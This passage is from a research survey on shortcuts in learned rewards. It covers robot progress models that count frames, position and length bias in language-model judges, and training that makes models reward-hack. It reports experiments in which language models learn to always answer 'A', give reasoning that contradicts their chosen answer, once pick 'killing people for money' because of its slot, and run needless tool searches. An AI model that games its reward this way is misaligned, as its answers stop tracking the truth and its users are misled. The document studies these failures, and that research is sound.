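- similar behaviour in the two runs
- novelty compared with earlier pairs
- a starting state in which the agent's policy strongly prefers some actions
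- a second run that earns a high reward, and so is one that an agent trained on this reward might plausibly produce
- short runs

Wehner and colleagues compared a random baseline with two ways of generating the second run. One is a tree search, which tries many continuations from each state of the original run. The other deviates from the original run three times and then follows the policy. For the quality scores, higher is better.

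| | Tree search | Deviate and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |

To measure how much the explanations revealed, they trained neural networks on 800 of them and had the networks predict the reward of unseen runs. The networks learned most from the tree search's explanations, but the correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so the predictions explained at most 36% of the variation in reward. Linear models reached correlations of only 0.1 to 0.4 and learned more from the second method than from the tree search, so the best explanations depend on the learner. The tests involved no human participants and covered one rather noisy reward in one gridworld.

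That gridworld also has a positional cue that these explanations cannot expose. In its burning building, the true reward is 10 for each person rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. The people and obstacles start in random places, but the extinguisher is always in the bottom right corner, and the agent uses it by standing on its square. The networks' input for using the extinguisher is just the number of steps spent at that square's coordinates, (6, 6). Two runs could show that the learned reward is higher on that square, but someone would have to move the extinguisher to find out whether the reward depends on the extinguisher or the corner.

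### When an edit misleads

Wehner and colleagues avoided editing single states partly to rule out impossible situations, where a learned reward may give meaningless outputs even if it works well in ordinary use. Wulfe and colleagues measured this in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. They used regression to learn a copy of a hand-written reward, and policies trained on either reward earned 12.0 on average. But the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, which involves scoring impossible jumps between states, was 0.690, close to the 0.71 of an unrelated reward. Its DARD distance, which stays close to possible transitions, was only 0.028.

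Training on randomly paired states, including impossible jumps, lowered the EPIC distance to 0.014, and the resulting policies still earned 11.9. Impossible edits are therefore less of a problem in training data, where they come with correct labels, than in tests of a reward that was not trained on anything like them. A strange score for a scene where a cup overlaps a laptop is, by itself, weak evidence that the reward is wrong in ordinary scenes.

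An edit can also change two things at once, which is the "fat-hand" problem from the Atari experiments. In one example from Netanyahu et al., GEM moves the square away and rotates the triangle around the circle in the same question. A "yes" answer supports both changes, but a "no" could be due to either one.

Sometimes the editing tool makes the second change by accident. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied this in reward models for text, using a language model to rewrite responses. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. When the language model rewrote these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel would seem to lower the score by 2 points.

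To correct for this, Reber and colleagues rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. Both rewrites of the review lacked typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as they added more typos, while the estimate from one rewrite became increasingly wrong. The method relies on rewrites having similar side effects in both directions and on those effects simply adding to the score. As a further precaution, *RewardExplainer* (2026) instructs its editing model to return nothing if it can't make a suitably controlled edit.

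Moving the laptop away from the arm also moves it away from the cup, and moving it back reverses both changes, so making both edits would not show which distance matters. It would help to move only the cup further away, leaving the laptop under the arm. If the person still objects to the movement, the distance between the cup and the laptop cannot be the whole reason.

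## Robot progress models and place in the video

Robots can also learn rewards from video, and these rewards can depend on when something happens as well as where. A progress model uses a task instruction and a robot's camera images to estimate how far the task has advanced, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates during the task are useful because a success signal at the end doesn't show which of several hundred actions helped.

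Many progress models learn from successful videos in which frame $t$ of $T$ is labeled $t/T$, the fraction of the video that has elapsed. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) treat this fraction as a value function for the expert in the video. A progress model therefore estimates closeness to the goal, as a critic does, although researchers use it as a source of reward.

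Time labels take little work to produce because nobody has to judge the frames. But a frame's place in the sequence predicts its label just as well as the state of the objects does.

### Counting frames

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf, and every video has ten evenly spaced frames. One model ignores the images and outputs the frame number divided by ten. In the failed run below, the cup slips out of the gripper after frame 6.

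| Frame | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in a successful run | on table | in gripper | in the air | at the shelf | on shelf |
| Time label | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Frame counter's output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Cup in the failed run | on table | in gripper | in the air | on table | on table |
| Frame counter's output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reasonable output | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | below 0.6 | below 0.6 |

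The frame counter has zero error on every successful video, including videos of new tasks. Adding failed runs to the training data doesn't help if they also have time labels, because a final frame showing the cup on the table would then be labeled 1.0.

The harm depends on how researchers use the output. Many systems use it as the potential in potential shaping, so the robot receives a bonus for each increase in estimated progress. The frame counter gives a bonus of 0.1 for every step (ignoring the discount), including the step on which the cup falls. Ng and colleagues showed that shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so the main harm is that the robot gets no guidance. That guarantee doesn't apply if researchers use the output as the reward itself or to choose which recordings a policy learns from.

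### Shuffled frames and reversed video

Ma and colleagues found the same bias in a model they had not trained on time labels. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general vision-language model, 30 frames from a robot video and asked what percentage of the task was complete in each. When the frames were in order, the percentages tended to rise steadily whatever the robot did. Ma and colleagues suggest that such models learn to rely on chronology because their training videos are in order.

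Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles a video's frames before the model sees them. The first frame stays in place as an anchor, because many videos would look equally plausible in reverse. The predictions are then put back in chronological order, and the score is the rank correlation between predicted progress and time. A model that only counted frames would score a perfect 1 on a successful video in its original order, but about 0 on average if the video were shuffled.

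Successful and failed runs had nearly the same distribution of correlations without shuffling, but with it the distributions differed enough to help detect success. Classifying a run as successful when its correlation exceeded 0.5 gave 71% accuracy in six simulated two-armed tasks, compared with 62% for asking the model directly whether the task had succeeded.

A bad view can also lower the correlation. The average correlation was 0.74 on one large robot dataset but −0.01 on another, DROID, where many low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or hid the arm or the objects.

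In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a progress model on about five demonstrations per task, plus a large public collection of robot videos. They created artificial failures by playing part of a video forwards and then backwards, with labels that fall during the reversed part. For instance, a video of a robot grasping a cup then appears to show the robot grasping the cup and letting go.

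Zhang, Luo and colleagues used a transformer, which normally receives a marker for each frame's place in the sequence. They warned that it could "cheat" by reading progress off these markers, so they marked only the first frame. They then tested marking every frame or leaving out the reversed video. Both columns show rank correlations on unseen simulated tasks.

| Version | Progress against time, successful videos | Ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful runs |
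|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Every frame marked | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No reversed video | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Marking every frame improved the score on successful videos but worsened the ranking of real attempts, so someone who tested only on successful videos would have chosen the worse reward.

### Three shortcuts in RynnValue

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the number of seconds left until the task is complete instead of progress as a fraction. For an observation at time $t_i$ in a task completed at $t_G$, the target is $\max(0, t_G - t_i)$. A second output estimates the time from each observation to the next one shown, which is negative when the video jumps back. The model learned from more than 7,000 hours of video, in clips of eight observations each. Three features of its training each remove a different shortcut.

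Random sampling intervals prevent the model from relying on regular spacing. If the observations are always 3 seconds apart and the last one shows the finished task, the correct answers are 21, 18, 15 and so on down to 0. A model that has learned this pattern can produce most of the answers without using most of the images.

Shuffling and rewinding make place in the sequence a less reliable cue. Half of the training sequences are in random order. The other half mostly move forwards, with a 30% chance of a backward jump at each step.

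The third shortcut is to extrapolate from earlier estimates. The network computes its estimate for each observation at a group of special tokens, and attention normally lets later parts of the sequence use information from earlier ones. After internal estimates of 20 and 15 seconds, the network could estimate 10 without using the next image. Huang and colleagues therefore block attention between the groups. They also block attention from later images to earlier groups, since information about earlier estimates could otherwise reach later groups through those images.

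The test used 976 runs from six datasets outside the model's training data, with failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at each task. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. The last column gives the approximate share of pairs ranked correctly, calculated from $\tau$ assuming no ties.

| Version | Kendall's $\tau$ | Pairs in the right order |
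|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 | 85% |
| No language training | 0.622 | 81% |
| No attention limits in training | 0.611 | 81% |
| No estimates of time between observations | 0.578 | 79% |
| Evenly spaced observations | 0.207 | 60% |
| No shuffling or rewinding | 0.159 | 58% |

The large drop without shuffling makes sense because the test ranks runs by the estimated time left at the last observation, unless the model classifies the video as not matching the instruction. A model that relies on place in the sequence predicts that the last observation is close to completion in every run, so it can hardly separate failures from successes. Spacing the observations evenly caused almost as large a drop, even with shuffling on. Perhaps the model could work out the original order from the images and then use the regular spacing to estimate the time left.

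The attention limits have a smaller and less straightforward effect. They help during training, but Huang and colleagues remove them when using the model, which raises $\tau$ from 0.646 to 0.704, perhaps because earlier estimates carry useful context about the run. They acknowledge that a ranking based on the last observation can't show whether the model responds better to setbacks along the way. Their evidence on setbacks is one example, in which estimated progress fell sharply as the robot moved away from a productive state.

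On the same benchmark, GVL scored 0.199 and a retrained version of ReWiND 0.014. The systems also differ in their underlying models and training data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of shuffling or reversed video.

RynnValue also helped real robots learn. Across four tasks, policies trained on recorded runs succeeded 82.5% of the time with its shaping bonus and 63.8% with the bonus from Robometer, the strongest earlier progress model. But when Huang and colleagues used RynnValue to discard low-quality segments before training one policy for all four tasks, success at placing a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. They suspect the model discarded useful segments because the outside cameras didn't show whether the grip was stable.

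### Labels for real setbacks

Shuffled or reversed demonstrations contain only states that occur in demonstrations. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds real failures and setbacks to the training data. After a robot drops a cup, it is hard to say how far along the task is, but it is clearly less far along than just before the drop. The labels therefore record which of two moments shows more progress, rather than a percentage for each.

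They distinguish four kinds of event: a stall, a setback with recovery, a setback without recovery, and a run that makes no further progress. For a setback with recovery, let $p_a$ be the model's output before the loss, $p_r$ its output after the recovery and $p_t$ its output in between. The penalty is

$$\big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2,$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0 and the margin $m$ is usually 0.1. If the output is 0.6 before the drop and after the recovery but 0.7 while the cup lies on the table, the penalty is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. It disappears once the output for the cup on the table is 0.5 or lower. Successful runs without such events keep their time labels.

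Nie and colleagues compared five versions of the training, all starting from the same model. They used each version to shape the reward for policies on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per task. Average success covers all of policy training, and final success is from the last evaluation. The fourth column shows how often the model's output was lower after an unrecovered setback than before it. The last column shows how much the output varied within a run.

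| Continued training | Average success | Final success | Lower after setback | Range of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% | 41.6% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and preferences between runs | 19.4% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 0.568 |
| Event relations | 8.3% | 17.9% | 58.9% | 0.002 |
| Time labels and event relations | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.510 |
| Same data mix, relation penalty off | 19.1% | 53.0% | 44.9% | 0.582 |

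Results from the last version suggest that the relation penalty produced most of the gain, rather than the change in how often each kind of run appeared in training. The model trained on relations alone ordered the most moments correctly, but without time labels to set the scale, its outputs were all close to zero and the shaping bonus was too small to guide the policy.

The version trained on preferences distinguished successful runs from failed ones with 95% accuracy, but its policies did no better than those trained with time labels alone. As in Tien and colleagues' robot arm experiments, accurate comparisons of whole runs did not guarantee a useful reward.

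Even the best combination lowered its output after a setback in only 54.5% of comparisons, little better than chance, though this diagnostic covers just 46 runs. Each version also had only one reward model, so the five policy runs don't show how much the results would vary if the reward model were trained again. On physical robots, however, the full system averaged 60.0% success on three insertion tasks after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8% for Robometer.

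Frame counting is unlikely to explain the remaining errors, because the model isn't told how long the run has lasted. It receives only the opening image, the five most recent frames, and sometimes an image of the goal. Something in the images, such as the arm's posture, may be serving as a proxy for elapsed time.

### How researchers evaluate progress models

A survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, groups current evaluations by whether they measure agreement with reference labels, robustness to new conditions, or usefulness for tasks such as training policies. Agreement can mean matching the reference percentages, recovering the order of frames or ranking different runs. Some benchmarks also pair a video with the wrong instruction, which would expose a model that only counts frames because its output would stay the same.

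According to the survey, tests based only on steady successes can't separate progress from elapsed time, so tests should include failures, reversals, plateaus and recoveries. The survey also notes that a better policy doesn't prove the progress estimates are accurate, since exploration and the policy's design affect the result too.

Researchers still regard reliance on elapsed time as a problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model to compare two neighbouring moments, with the instruction "Do not use elapsed time alone as evidence of progress." The model can only answer that the task moved forwards or backwards, so this version of the test can't measure whether it recognises a stall.

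### The arm or the object

In successful videos, the arm reaches the shelf together with the cup, so a model could estimate progress from the arm alone. Shuffling or reversing the frames doesn't remove this cue, because every frame still comes from a successful video. When a lifting motion is reversed, the cup and the arm descend together, whereas in a real drop the cup falls while the arm stays up.

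The table compares a frame counter with a model that follows only the arm. It illustrates the reasoning and does not report an experiment.

| Test | Frame counter | Arm follower |
|---|---|---|
| Successful video in order | passes | passes |
| Successful video in reverse | fails | passes |
| Cup falls, arm continues to the shelf | fails | fails |
| Cup starts elsewhere, arm repeats its old path | fails | fails |

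A progress model can be right to respond to the arm, because before the robot touches the cup, the arm's approach is the only progress. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) uses a reward calculated from a simulator's internal state. Before contact, the reward measures how much of the approach the arm has completed, and after contact it measures what has happened to the object. A fair test of a progress model should therefore concentrate on what happens after contact.

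There seems to be little direct evidence on whether progress models follow the arm, and few tests that move the target while the arm repeats its old path. The closest benchmark, in *ReViP* (2026), has eight simulated tasks in which the robot drops the object, the target swaps places with a distractor, or the target and its destination both move. But it tests policies, which might fail for reasons that don't apply to a progress model. *CriticHack* found that Robometer favoured the cube from one starting position, but that result concerns the object's position, not the arm's.

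The benchmark's edits could be adapted to test progress models. An experimenter could take a simulated run in which the arm carries the cup to the shelf, then render it again with the same arm movements but the cup left on the table. If estimated progress still climbed to 1, the model would be tracking the arm's movements or the elapsed time in the video. Showing the model the same frames in a different order would help determine which.

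## Language models: answer position and response order

Language models can also learn to rely on position, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on questions whose correct answer was always option A. They compare this to CoinRun, where the coin is always at the end of the level.

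### Training with the answer always at A

Mishra and colleagues turned 1,266 mathematical word problems into questions with four options. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program rewarded the correct letter and the required format, but not the quality of the reasoning. This reward was correct for every training question and there was no reward model, so the results concern trained policies rather than a learned reward.

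The test had 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the score from always choosing A. When the researchers trained the same model with shuffled options, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Llama 3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, also learned to choose A 94% of the time, but the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't learn this shortcut, so size alone doesn't explain which models learn it.

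The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and it often contradicted their choice. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but it answered A when $2 was option D. Mishra and colleagues counted how often the reasoning was right but the chosen option was wrong. They used a program to check the final number in the reasoning and a language model as a judge.

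| Model | Program, trained on shuffled options | Program, trained on A | Judge, trained on shuffled options | Judge, trained on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 28.6% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 19.3% | 5.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 15.6% | 2.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 5.4% |

The two measures differ too much to give a reliable rate, especially for Qwen2.5-3B. But both rose sharply in the first three models, which could evidently still do much of the mathematics. The order of training may have contributed, because the models answered with only a letter in the first stage and gave the letter before the reasoning in the second. They could therefore have learned to choose A before they had a chance to write out their reasoning first. Training only in the final format would test this.

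The habit also spread to other questions. Mishra and colleagues asked for career advice and offered two options, honest work and killing people for money. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on A, chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B, so the model was following the letter. After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when that was option A. Other models recovered almost completely on the mathematics test.

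### How often the cue has to hold

In that experiment, the cue agreed with the correct answer every time. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how often the cue agreed, using a piece of text as the cue instead of a position. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for running code. In the main condition, every factual question ended with an instruction to put the final answer between tags, and no mathematics problem did.

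They then gave the trained policy new mathematics problems with and without the instruction. These problems don't need web searches, and the table shows how many percentage points the instruction added to the search rate. Agreement is the share of factual questions among the training questions that had the instruction.

| Agreement in training | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K |
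|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The shortcut largely disappeared between 80% and 70%. In CoinRun, moving the coin in only 2% of levels helped greatly. This difference may arise because a CoinRun agent that ignores a moved coin often loses the reward, while a language model can search needlessly, ignore the results and still answer correctly. Exceptions to the cue would then do little to discourage the shortcut. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for searches that a language-model judge labelled unnecessary, the effect of the cue fell to almost zero.

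The threshold comes from one cue, one model and one training run per setting, so it may not hold elsewhere. Cues that suggested running code had little effect when the researchers attached them to the mathematics problems. The model had barely improved at those problems during training, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only once a model has learned to use the tool well.

### The swap test

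A learned reward for language models can score each response separately, or it can compare two responses and pick the better one. The second kind includes pairwise reward models, which are trained for the purpose, and general language models prompted to act as judges. Researchers can test such a model for position bias by swapping the two responses and running the comparison again. The same response wins both times if the model chooses by the text, but if it chooses by position, the winner is whichever response is in the favoured position, first or second.

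Swapping the two responses isolates the effect of order better than most edits because it leaves every word of both unchanged. The test also needs no correct labels, since order can't affect which response is better. But passing it doesn't show that a verdict is right, because a judge that always picks the longer response would also pass.

As a simplified model, suppose a judge picks the first response whenever

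$$q_1 - q_2 + c > 0,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are its estimates of the two responses' quality and $c$ is its bias towards the first slot. If $c = 1$ and one response is better by 0.4, whichever comes first wins. If it is better by 2, it wins in either order. The share of verdicts that flip therefore depends on how close the responses are as well as on the bias, and flip rates from different datasets are not directly comparable.

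In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Each of four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with the article either before or after the summaries. The table shows how often a judge chose the summary in the same position both times.

| Judge | Article first: first slot | Article first: second slot | Summaries first: first slot | Summaries first: second slot |
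|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

Between 24% and 53% of verdicts followed the slot. In seven of the eight cases, the favoured slot was the one next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured the first response in one layout and the second in the other, so testing only one layout would have misidentified the cue.

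Other measurements also show large differences between judges. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers were swapped. They chose the first slot both times in 15.0% and the second in 4.2%. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite preference in Claude Haiku 4.5 when it judged summaries. Of 908 pairs on which its verdicts were inconsistent, it chose the second slot both times in 794 and the first in one.

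Models trained specifically as pairwise rewards have the same problem. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a reward model called RRM-7B was 75.8% accurate on one instruction-following benchmark with the responses in one order and 29.6% accurate with every pair reversed. The paper's own model, trained with randomly ordered responses, varied by an average of only 1.3 points across six tests. It also differed from RRM-7B in other ways, so random order may not explain the whole improvement.

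The way researchers read a judge's verdict can exaggerate the bias. To save computation, they sometimes take whichever verdict the judge rates as the more likely first word, instead of letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which a judge had not committed to a verdict. Verdicts flipped on 89.7% of them with this shortcut and on 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer.

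Letting judges declare a tie, on its own, increased inconsistency in six of Zarei and colleagues' eight cases, partly because judges declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other. When judges assessed each summary on separate criteria, having them write an analysis first and also allowing ties reduced inconsistency by 44% to 65%. But the judges then mostly declared ties, and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

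### What order bias does to training

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested an order-biased reward by training an image generator on the verdicts of a judge that compared its images in pairs. When the judge saw each pair in one order only, the first image won 62.5% of the time. Training on these verdicts gave results 3.84 points worse than training on verdicts from both orders. The paper describes the bias as consistent with this gap but doesn't claim to show that it caused the gap.

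Unlike the mouse in the maze, which can walk to the corner, the generator cannot control which slot its image will occupy. It therefore cannot learn to exploit the position bias, which instead adds noise to its reward. The damage was greater when the researchers used the judge to pick the best of eight images. The bias directly favoured images early in the list, and the picks were 16.4 points worse than those made using both orders.

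### Scoring each response separately

A reward model that scores one response at a time, such as the standard Bradley-Terry reward model, cannot be biased by the order in which two responses are listed. It computes $r(x, a)$ from only the prompt $x$ and response $a$, so neither the other response $b$ nor the order is an input. The preference depends on $r(x,a) - r(x,b)$, and exchanging the responses only reverses the sign of this difference.

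Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two kinds of language-model judge. They rewarded the pairwise judge only when it picked the better response in both orders. The other judge scored each response from 0 to 10, and they rewarded it when the better response scored higher. This judge is consistent across orders by design, although it can give two responses the same score.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that asking which response is better gives more dependable results than asking for a separate score for each, even though the first slot had an average advantage of 8.6 points in pairwise judging. Running every comparison in both orders cancels a constant slot advantage and keeps the dependability of pairwise judging, but it doubles the computation.

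*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges that choose a score from a written list can still show a different positional bias, favouring a particular place in the list. When five scores were rearranged, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place too often and Gemma-3-27B the fifth.

### Editing the text of a response

Length is a more dangerous cue than order because the policy controls it. If a reward model favours long answers, a policy can raise its reward by padding its answers. In Zarei and colleagues' experiment, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. After the models revised their summaries to nearly equal lengths, the longer one won 57%. But the revisions could also have changed the content, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

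Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits during the training of an explicit reward model. For each human comparison, they make several versions of the preferred response, for example without headings, repeated sentences or flattering phrases, and leave the rejected response alone. Let $m$ be the preferred response's lead in reward before editing and $m_k$ its lead after edit $k$. The sensitivity $s$ and the comparison's weight $w$ in training are

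$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m-m_k| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_k<0]\Big), \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1-s).$$

The second term adds a penalty $\mu$ whenever an edit reverses the preference. Suppose the lead is 0.5, removing the headings reduces it to 0.1, and removing a repeated summary reduces it to −0.1. The average change is 0.5, and one of the two edits reverses the preference. With $\mu = 0.2$, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the comparison counts for 0.4 of its usual weight. The method recalculates the weights as the reward model changes.

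This raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark designed so that style can mislead, from 41.3% to 50.0% with Qwen3-4B as the base model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with Qwen3-8B. Guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model improved from worse than chance to chance. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the result was worse than with no weighting. They did not test whether the improved rewards led to better policies.

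The method depends on edits that change only the style. In a gridworld, an experimenter can move the goal by changing a few pixels, and a program can calculate the correct reward for the new state. Shortening an answer, however, means deleting words, and someone has to decide whether those words mattered. Liu and colleagues require an edited chat response to share at least 55% of its words with the original, and a mathematical one to share at least 85% and keep every number. Deleting the word "not" from a long answer could reverse its meaning and still pass these checks. The researchers acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave part of the cue in place. If an edit makes a response worse, a correct reward should fall, but under this method the fall would count as evidence of a shortcut.

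*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes shortcuts in theory as transformations of a response, such as making it longer. In practice, its method, PRISM, measures features of existing responses rather than rewriting them. A program counts characters and calculates the share of distinct words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user). Training penalises the squared correlation between the reward and each feature. It also requires a larger reward lead for the preferred response when the two responses have similar features, so that the reward has to depend on some other difference between them.

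A reward's correlation with length and its response to edits measure different things. Suppose a question has three parts and complete answers tend to be longer. A correct reward would correlate with length, and penalizing that correlation would push its scores away from the right ones. The same reward would pass a test that adds padding without content, because its score would not rise.

On RM-Bench, PRISM's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Its average accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the best earlier model in the comparison, but on the hard pairs it scored 46.9%, still below chance. Removing the overall correlation with a few measured features evidently did not stop the reward model from preferring the worse response in a pair because of its style.
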